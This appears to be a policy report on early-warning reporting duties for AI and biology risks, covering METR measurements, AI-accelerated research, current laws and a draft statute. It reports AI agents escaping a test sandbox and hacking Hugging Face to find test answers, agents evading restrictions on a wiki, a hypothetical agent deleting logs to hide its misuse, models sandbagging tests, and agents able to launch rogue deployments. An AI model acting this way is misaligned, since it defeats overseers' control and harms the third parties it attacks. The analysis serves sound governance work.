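A regulator who had set the trigger in early 2025, using the seven-month doubling time, would have chosen 610 hours. At the present rate, models would go from 610 to 2,000 hours in about six months, so the regulator would get about six months' notice instead of a year. A trigger of 200 hours would also give about six months' notice if the doubling time fell to 1.8 months on the day a model reached it.

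Steady acceleration is worse than a single jump. If the next doubling of task length takes 3.6 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, any number of doublings would fit within 36 months. Shortages of chips, electricity or data would presumably stop task length from becoming infinite. But a regulator who assumed a constant doubling time would get less and less warning of the danger.

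The calculation also assumes that somebody tests the strongest models promptly. METR needs at least one or two weeks per model and does not test all of them. Companies also use models internally before they release them. If the internal models are three months ahead, a trigger based on public models has to be lower by a further factor of 1.8, at about 110 hours instead of 200.

Finally, the calculation assumes that danger begins at a particular task length, which nobody has shown. A drafter can use the factor of ten to work out how far below a chosen length to set the trigger, but choosing that length remains a matter of judgement.

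### Signs that AI is speeding up AI research

AI that accelerates AI research is an especially important indicator because it can speed progress toward almost every other milestone, which shortens the notice that all the other indicators give.

Anthropic invited METR to investigate this in the late summer of 2026. Over about 11 weeks, METR's researchers examined the company's internal data and did about 15 interviews. They published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The blogger Zvi quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On a combined index of test scores, Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that progress had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised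 if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Its best guess was that Anthropic's own use of AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, Rodriguez reports. On the simplest reading, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. The researchers also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress over the next twelve months, such as a shortage of data or experimental compute, and saw no significant ones. They were not confident in that conclusion, because their view changed several times as they learned more.

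Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That worry is fair, and it also makes reports on engineered organisms hard to publish. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that the finding covers only well-specified tasks. On the other hand, METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, and McCandlish said that many of its conclusions matched his own.

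Anthropic has said that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24. Working from that figure in July, METR's Thomas Kwa concluded that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output (Kwa 2026). Research need not speed up as much, because researchers still have to wait for their experiments to run. Kwa thought the overall speed-up might reach a factor of two in the next year or so. By October, METR's best estimate was that the speed-up at Anthropic was already about twofold.

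OpenAI has published another kind of evidence, pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before the company trains it for particular uses. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the loss of successive models on the company's own code. It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and OpenAI's major results in mathematics began with a model whose loss was about 0.76. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The usual scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

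This is good evidence that progress has sped up, but weaker evidence that AI is the reason. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

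One advantage of using loss as a trigger is that companies already track it closely. Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they can better understand and monitor their models. But nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70 and admits that he does not know what they will be. A loss threshold therefore would not correspond to a known danger, as an asteroid's impact probability does.

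The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. All the update's authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the author with the earliest forecast gave only even odds of such AI arriving before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already accelerating research at one company, so the forecast probably shouldn't count as separate confirmation. Still, it shows how quickly a danger that seemed several years away can move to within about a year.

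### Reasons to distrust the measurements

Once models pass nearly all the tasks in a test, the test is a poor measure of further progress. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) cites a model whose task length METR could place only between 5 and 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, which is more than a year's growth at the current rate. A reporting threshold set within that range might have been crossed months earlier or might still be more than half a year away. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its older tasks. It has since added longer tasks, on which public models reach up to 27 hours.

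Another of METR's measurements failed because AI had become so useful. METR had been comparing how fast software developers worked with and without AI tools. By early 2026, METR (2026) found that many developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who remained were probably the ones AI helped least, so the trial was likely to understate the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which drove others away.

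A model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list this among the behaviours researchers have already documented, and OpenAI expects it to become more common as models improve. If a model performed below its real ability, the trigger would come too late. This problem affects test scores more than pretraining loss or the amount of code a company merges, because those two measurements don't depend on how a model behaves during a test. A warning duty that used several kinds of measurement would be harder to defeat.

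Critics also dispute the link between test results and danger. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's tasks are unlike real work because a computer can score them, they involve no other agents, and mistakes seldom carry a penalty. He also considers the sample of people who provided the human completion times too small and too biased. Some of METR's newer results support his claim that the tasks differ from real work. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If models cannot choose good research questions, they may be a long way from replacing researchers.

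The gap between tests and real work looks large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their task length on real work was therefore roughly three hours, compared with up to 27 hours for public models on METR's tasks. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ, but task length takes about eleven months to grow ninefold. If the danger depends on performance on real work, a trigger based on METR's tasks would come almost a year earlier than intended. An early trigger is safer than a late one, but it would produce more false alarms.

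Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that the gap is widening. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. This matters for any use that requires reliability. But OpenAI's figures also show rapid growth at lower success rates. Its agents succeeded 23% of the time on tasks of two to four hours in March, and 35% of the time on tasks of four to eight hours in October. The length of task they completed about a quarter of the time thus more than doubled in seven months. Someone trying to cause harm, or an AI that can make many attempts, may not need an 80% success rate.

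Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the most general objection, which is that no scale of AI ability has equal steps the way the Celsius scale does, so nobody can establish whether a model is "twice as good" as the last. This undermines any claim that ten times the task length means ten times the danger. A trigger can still work, because it needs only a measurement that reliably reaches one level some months before models reach another, whether or not the steps between them are equal.

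METR's growth rate seems more reliable than its estimates for individual models. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would mean that the length of tasks models can complete grows by a factor of about 8 to 13 over twelve months. But a systematic error in the human times could change the estimated task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If a regulator had defined the dangerous level in true human hours, an error of that size would shift the warning by more than four months.

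### Whether the trigger has already been met

Anthropic's own threshold is the obvious one to use, since the company chose it before knowing the result. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from its models automating research as very low. METR (2026) reviewed that report in May and judged that it did not adequately support the conclusion. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but estimated it at less than a factor of two.

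A private version of the August report was less certain. Its central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

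METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold, and it found that the public report understated the acceleration overall. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the later investigation that Anthropic has now crossed the threshold. McCandlish promised in his November statement that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

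The disagreement shows how hard it is to apply a threshold of exactly two to a quantity that METR could place only between 1.5 and 2.8. Anthropic had also promised stronger security and monitoring by the time it reached the threshold. A company in that position has some reason to prefer an estimate just below two, even if everyone involved is honest. A duty to report unless the company could rule out a factor of two would have required a report in August. A threshold of 1.5 would have had much the same effect.

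Crossing that line would not make the risk acute. On the means reading, the risk becomes acute only when an AI exists that could bring about the catastrophe. No available evidence shows that such an AI exists. The most worrying finding so far comes from a study of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises. It found that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a "minimal" rogue deployment, in which a group of them would run without anyone knowing. That is serious, but the agents were far from able to defeat everyone who tried to stop them.

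A one-year duty applies if the risk could become acute within twelve months, which is a lower bar. If public models can now handle tasks of 27 hours, the trend implies about 270 hours by late 2027, or nearly seven working weeks. Nobody knows whether an AI at that level could escape human control. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Even if the chance were a third of the lower figure, the danger would stay below a 1% threshold only if such systems carried a very small yearly risk of catastrophe.

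The answer therefore depends mostly on the standard of belief. It would be hard to show that AI risk will "probably" become acute within a year, so a duty modelled on American accounting rules would not yet apply. But there already seem to be reasonable grounds to think that it could, at least for a company whose research has roughly doubled in speed and whose outside reviewers saw no clear bottleneck in the coming year.

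If companies have already met a trigger when the law takes effect, it would produce one round of reports and then nothing new, much as the means reading would for nuclear weapons. The duty would need at least one more trigger for the next change. A good candidate is AI that makes major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. METR found that Anthropic's systems could not yet do this in October, but the company's researchers described signs that they might soon.

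## Advanced AI: what developers must report today

AI companies take many measurements that could give months of warning, but most of the laws in force require them to report only incidents. The few requirements to report on developments are either periodic or tied to computing power, which is a poor guide to what a model can do. As of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California now requires them too, as will New York and Illinois from the beginning of 2027.

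| Rule | Reports on incidents | Reports on developments | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | In force |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | "Without undue delay"; the Code allows 2 to 15 days | Notice that a model has crossed, or will cross, a compute threshold | In force |
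| New York's RAISE Act | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Same summaries as in California | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| US Commerce Department plan of 2024 | None | Quarterly notice of large training runs planned for the next six months | Never took effect |
| Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act | Within seven days | Within seven days, for dangerous capabilities | A bill in Congress |

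### California: incidents and quarterly summaries

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and some of its duties fall only on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model does this by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

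Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Three of the four kinds require actual harm: a catastrophic risk that materialises, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes death or injury. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. If a foreign government stole the most capable model in the world, the theft would not count as a critical safety incident until it led to someone's death or injury.

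The fourth kind requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This could work as an early warning, but the last condition gives the developer a lot of discretion. Suppose a company finds that a coding agent has been deleting logs to hide that it was using machines without permission. This is plainly deceptive, and nobody set out to elicit it. The company could still conclude that the episode did not materially raise the risk of fifty deaths, and not report it.

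Legislators wrote in the Act's findings that prompt reports would help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge". However, a new capability is not one of the four kinds of incident developers must report.

The quarterly summaries come closer to covering capabilities. Large developers must send the same office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. If a danger is visible twelve months before it becomes acute, quarterly reporting delays the warning by at most three months.

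Each company largely decides what its summaries contain, because it assesses the risk under a safety framework it writes itself. The Act sets no indicators or time horizon. Faster AI research is not in itself one of the three routes to a catastrophic risk, so a company could omit a doubling in its research speed, like the one METR found at Anthropic, and still send a complete and honest summary.

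The incident reports and summaries are exempt from California's public records law, though officials may pass incident reports to the governor, legislators or the federal government. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised annual report on incidents. It must also review each incident report from a developer, but the Act does not specify how it must respond. A large developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of any such developer's annual revenue.

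### New York and Illinois: faster reports of the same incidents

Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a developer has 72 hours to report an incident from when it determines that one has occurred, or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. Governor Kathy Hochul had wanted to copy California's 15 days and require a report only once an incident had definitely taken place. Legislators won the stricter rule in negotiations, according to City & State (2025).

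The lower standard of belief probably matters more than the shorter deadline, because a company can spend weeks investigating before it is certain. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that an OpenAI agent had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before its internal investigation finished.

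That breach might not have been reportable in New York either. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) defines a critical safety incident almost word for word as California does, so New York will learn of the same narrow set of events sooner. Illinois' new law, SB 315, also combines a 72-hour deadline with essentially the same definition.

New York is also stricter about reporting schedules and fines. A developer that wants to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months needs the state's agreement. Fines rise to as much as $3 million for repeat violations, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*.

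The state's new AI office can also go further without new legislation, because a clause reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) lets it consider additional reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The office could use this power to ask for reports of dangerous capabilities, though a developer might argue in court that such a rule went beyond what legislators intended.

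### The European Union: compute notices and serious incidents

The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model reaching 10²⁵ training operations, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computing power well ahead, so the notice can arrive before training is complete.

The trigger has become a poor warning. By most estimates, leading models have exceeded 10²⁵ operations since 2023, so the Commission can now expect a notice for almost every major new model. Each notice identifies a model that falls under the stricter rules for "systemic risk", but does not show whether the model can do anything new.

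Developers of those models must also report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The Act's definition, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers incidents that lead to:

- death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
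- breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Commission has issued guidance that adds cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta note that it isn't binding.

The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other cases. The theft of a model's weights counts as a cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt.

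Signatories also agree to estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. No other rule in force comes as close to requiring a forecast. But the Code sets no date or probability threshold for issuing a warning, so a company could shorten the estimate in its safety framework from three years to ten months without triggering one.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and that an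 order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine.

### Washington: a lapsed plan and several bills

In September 2024, under President Joe Biden, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring companies to give notice each quarter if they planned, in the next six months, to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or acquire a very large computing cluster. Companies that reported such plans would then have had 30 days to answer questions on matters such as security and safety test results. The department never finalized the proposal, which relied on an executive order that President Donald Trump revoked in January 2025.

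This was a real attempt to learn about developments in advance, although it covered only the next six months. It would have missed some important ones. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's recent acceleration, so an official who read only training plans might have seen nothing unusual.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has introduced a bill that covers dangerous capabilities as well as incidents. According to his office's release, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, the Commerce Department would designate models that pose significant risks to national security or public safety, and their developers would have seven days to report a discovery. The list of reportable discoveries includes the theft of weights and models that try to evade oversight or resist shutdown, with no mention of death or injury. It also includes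 capabilities that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or chemical or biological threats, and evidence that a model can autonomously accelerate the development of more powerful AI.

In the most serious cases, such as evidence that a model can improve itself, the Commerce Department would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs. If the 48 hours began when the department received the developer's report, Congress would hear within nine days of the discovery.

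Moran's bill would create an early warning duty, since developers would have to report a capability before anyone had used it to do harm, but it has no twelve-month horizon. A company that expected its next model, due in the spring, to be able to improve itself would have nothing to report until it had evidence that some model could. The word "autonomously" could also exclude much of what is happening now. If researchers using AI work twice as fast but still choose the experiments, their employer could argue that no model is accelerating research by itself.

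Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three larger proposals that were before Congress in early December: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, where they might notice a development without waiting for a report, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Neither these proposals nor Moran's bill is law.

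The White House has relied on voluntary commitments. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed its Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 and promised four layers of controls and audits. On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An outside auditor might well spot a dangerous development, but under a voluntary accord the company could keep the finding to itself without breaking the law.

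### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

On 9 July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents got out of the test environment onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. The agents were apparently trying to get a good score, and no one was injured.

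In California, the breach was not one of the three kinds of incident that require death, injury or catastrophic damage. Whether the deception clause covers it is arguable. The agents got past OpenAI's controls, and the test was meant to elicit hacking but not an escape. But exploiting a software flaw is not obviously the same as deceiving their developer. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the standard in the state laws. Federal securities rules give public companies four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident, but only if they judge it material to investors, according to a Reuters explainer that CNA carried in September 2026.

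The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, had informed them before the incidents became public. Whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to do so is disputed. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition arguably excludes the breach, because it caused no death, serious property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, think that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

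A second dispute concerns testing. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so some lawyers think it did not apply. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules do not apply during the test phase, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If the official is right, the duty begins when a model escapes, and developers would not have to report a model that showed during a test that it could escape but did not.

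If all these rules had been in force and had covered the breach, and OpenAI had discovered it on the first day, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 12 July, the Code's five-day deadline on 14 July and California's fifteen-day deadline on 24 July.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, more than three weeks after the breach began. It sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In October, Hardwareluxx reported that the Commission considered the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and wanted more from OpenAI and Anthropic, but had not found a violation or imposed a penalty.

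In an earlier incident, from 11 May to 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left results and hints for one another on a German wiki for software developers. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, some of which also tried to get around their restrictions or exploit the site's security flaws, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026). OpenAI eventually sent the Commission a report on this incident as well, though a spokesman would not give the date.

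The wiki activity ended a week before the Hugging Face breach began. If OpenAI had noticed and reported it in June, regulators would have known before the breach that its agents were acting outside their limits on the open internet, and could have asked how it contained its tests. Incident reports can therefore give some early warning if they cover incidents too small to hurt anybody. OpenAI has since decided to draft standards for when and how to report such incidents.

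### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI warned that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. No AI reporting law specifically required the warning. Each company had made its discovery separately while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first, then published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which named no algorithms and withheld the methods. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and said that the newer American standards, meant to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected. Both brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

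This was not a critical safety incident under California's definition, because the models had not harmed or deceived anyone. A company that treated the discovery as a catastrophic risk from internal use would have had to mention it in its next summary, perhaps three months later. The EU's incident rules would not have required a report either, since nothing had gone wrong and the models were not on the market. Moran's bill probably would have applied, because it lists capabilities that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If the Commerce Department had designated the models, the companies would then have had seven days to report.

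The voluntary warning seems to have worked. On 2 December, three days before the public statement, the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The public statement also had a downside. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, even though the Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance.

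Conditions for disclosure were unusually favourable. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on the same cryptography as everyone else, so they had their own reasons to want it replaced, and the replacement already existed. Publishing such a discovery also advertises how capable a company's models are. A company that found that its own flagship model could evade control would have much more to lose by reporting it. The companies chose whom to tell and when. Britain heard through the United States, and no rule entitled any other country to be told.

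### What reviewers want added

According to CNA's explainer, a company in the United States that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear obligation to disclose it if there is no data breach, effect on investors or harm to consumers. Existing laws focus on harm to victims, so they may not cover a dangerous capability that nobody has used yet.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, is more favourable to California's approach. It describes a dilemma for governments, which may entrench bad policies if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence, with companies designing their own safeguards and officials checking their claims. Singer and colleagues still want California to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents, and to prepare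 for AI that fully automates AI research. Their group had ties to both government and AI companies: one writer has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has gone to OpenAI.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) lists the absence of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in British safeguards. The government's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers, and the committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that developers will disclose incidents.

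The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from the institute. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* explains that the proposals cover near misses as well as incidents. A material change in what a system can do would also trigger a new assessment. Because this trigger would depend on a development rather than an accident or a date, it is more useful for early warning than another incident deadline. But "material" would need a definition, or companies would decide for themselves when a model had changed enough to require an assessment.

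### The industry's case against wider duties

Companies complain that the existing duties are already too vague. DLA Piper reports broad industry criticism of the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which leaves many terms undefined or poorly explained. Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice in 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. This objection is partly valid, and it would apply more strongly to a duty to report anything that "could" become dangerous. It is also a reason to name specific capabilities, as Moran's bill begins to do.

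Another complaint is duplication. A single breakout could soon require reports to three American states and the EU, each with its own form and deadline. In August 2025 OpenAI asked California's governor to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. California and New York do let officials accept compliance with a federal reporting rule instead, if it is at least as strict, but Congress has not passed one.

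Companies also worry that reports could expose trade secrets or show rivals how to move faster, as Anthropic argued when it redacted METR's findings. The state laws already address much of this concern by exempting incident reports from public records requests, but hackers could still steal the reports. Fear of blame is harder to remove. The Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a report could still give investigators a place to start.

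The burden of extra reports looks manageable. If ten developers each reported one suspicious event a week, there would be 520 reports a year. If each report took an analyst two days, about five full-time analysts could read them all. Recruiting these analysts might be harder than paying them, because they would need to understand frontier models well and prefer working for a regulator to working for a laboratory.

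### Who protects the people who speak up

Some employees may disagree with their company's decision that a development is not reportable. California's law protects some of them if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They may tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to investigate, and the company may not punish them or use a contract to silence them. This protection is more forward-looking than the company's own reporting duty because it does not require an incident to have occurred.

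A whistleblower who sues over retaliation must show that her disclosure probably contributed to it. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have treated her the same way without the disclosure. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. They must share the disclosures with their directors every quarter, withholding each disclosure from any director accused in it.

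However, these protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, not contractors or outside evaluators. An engineer who trains models and notices that the newest one can do most of her team's research might not be covered. California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reported a violation, but a dangerous new capability may not be a violation.

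New York's AI safety law has no whistleblower protections, although earlier drafts had them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The EU's AI Office runs an anonymous inbox for people, including contractors, with inside knowledge of general-purpose models, and can ask them follow-up questions without learning who they are. An employer may still be able to identify someone who reports a result that only a few people knew about.

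Former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told British MPs in October 2026 that they had left over safety concerns, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee also heard that contracts and financial disincentives discourage staff from raising the alarm, and it wants ministers to create protected channels for them. An engineer whose shares are worth several million pounds may stay silent even where the law forbids her employer to punish her. None of these AI laws obliges an individual employee to report anything, whereas French auditors have a legal duty to raise the alarm and are protected when they do.

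## Drafting the duty: from trigger to response

Unlike Representative Moran's bill, the draft below covers risks that could become acute within twelve months and applies to biology laboratories as well as AI developers. No legislature or research group has published this draft, and nobody has tested it, though most of its parts come from existing laws and proposals.

### A draft in ten clauses

1. The duty covers AI and biology. A risk is acute once somebody has the means to kill at least ten million people without any further technical advance.
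2. Developers, laboratories and public agencies must report, and so must any outside reviewer whom the law requires them to hire.
3. They must report when they reach a milestone on a public list. They must also report any other development if they have reasonable grounds to believe that it could make a risk acute within twelve months.
4. Every three months, a senior officer must sign a statement that the organisation has nothing further to report.
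5. A first notice is due within 72 hours and a full report within 30 days. Every period in the law runs from the day when staff first had grounds to report.
6. The report goes to an independent national office, with simultaneous copies to a minister and the chair of a scientific panel.
7. The office keeps dangerous methods secret. Each year it publishes the number of reports and how many it confirmed. It releases the reports themselves after five years, unless a court agrees to a delay.
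8. Concealment brings a heavy fine. An organisation that misjudged a danger pays nothing if it wrote down honest reasons at the time.
9. The organisation may not take the next dangerous step, which the list or the office names, for up to 120 days. The office must reach a decision by day 90, and by day 120 the minister must act or explain to parliament why not.
10. The law lapses after five years unless parliament renews it.

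The 72-hour deadline is taken from New York's law and the three-month cycle from California's. The definition in clause 1, the written-reasons defence in clause 8 and the time limits in clause 9 are new, so they deserve the most scepticism.

Clause 1 sets the threshold at ten million deaths instead of extinction, so that nobody can withhold a report on the grounds that some people would survive. This also covers disasters that humanity would survive, which means more false alarms. The clause uses the means reading of "acute", which needs no estimate of a yearly probability. It leaves out asteroids, whose data are already public, and nuclear weapons, which have existed for decades.

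### Who reports

The draft places the duty first on the organisation that does the work, such as a developer or laboratory. A duty on government agencies alone would avoid the conflict of interest that these organisations face, but an agency may learn of a dangerous result only months later. A duty on states alone, like the one to notify the WHO, has the same delay, because the laboratory must tell its government before the government can tell anyone else.

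The organisation's staff may disagree with it. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an invented company whose AI is speeding up its research tenfold. Some employees are alarmed but don't know which official to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. The paper recommends hotlines staffed by specialists, regular government interviews with employees, and inspectors who work inside the companies, as they do in nuclear safety. Inspectors are expensive and may come to share the company's view of the risks, but they could notice a result that managers had persuaded themselves not to report.

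The duty is harder to apply to outside reviewers. METR could examine Anthropic's data only because the company invited it. If every reviewer had to report what it found, companies might stop inviting them. The draft therefore binds only reviewers that the law requires a company to hire, since the company cannot avoid them by declining to invite them.

### What sets off a report

A list of milestones is the easiest trigger to obey and enforce. In biology, the list might begin with a working mirror ribosome and a complete mirror genome. In AI, it might include a model that does the most important parts of model training without human help. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes something similar for an imagined US government project to build artificial general intelligence. Technical teams would report every quarter, whenever effective compute grew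 by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed capability. The reporting thresholds would be well below those for a pause, so that leaders hear of a danger before they have to stop work.

Lists go out of date, however. Every leading company may pass a milestone, as happened with the EU's compute threshold, or a new method may bypass it. Israel's analysts relied on an outdated milestone in 1973, when they waited for Egypt to acquire certain aircraft. The office would probably need to revise its AI list every six months.

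Companies can also game a fixed threshold by stopping just short of it or rushing to cross it before the rule applies. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts a solution from bank regulation. Ordinary safeguards would depend on averages over recent weeks or months, which are harder to manipulate, while a dangerous test result would tighten the controls immediately. Only the immediate trigger suits a warning duty, because waiting for an average would delay the report.

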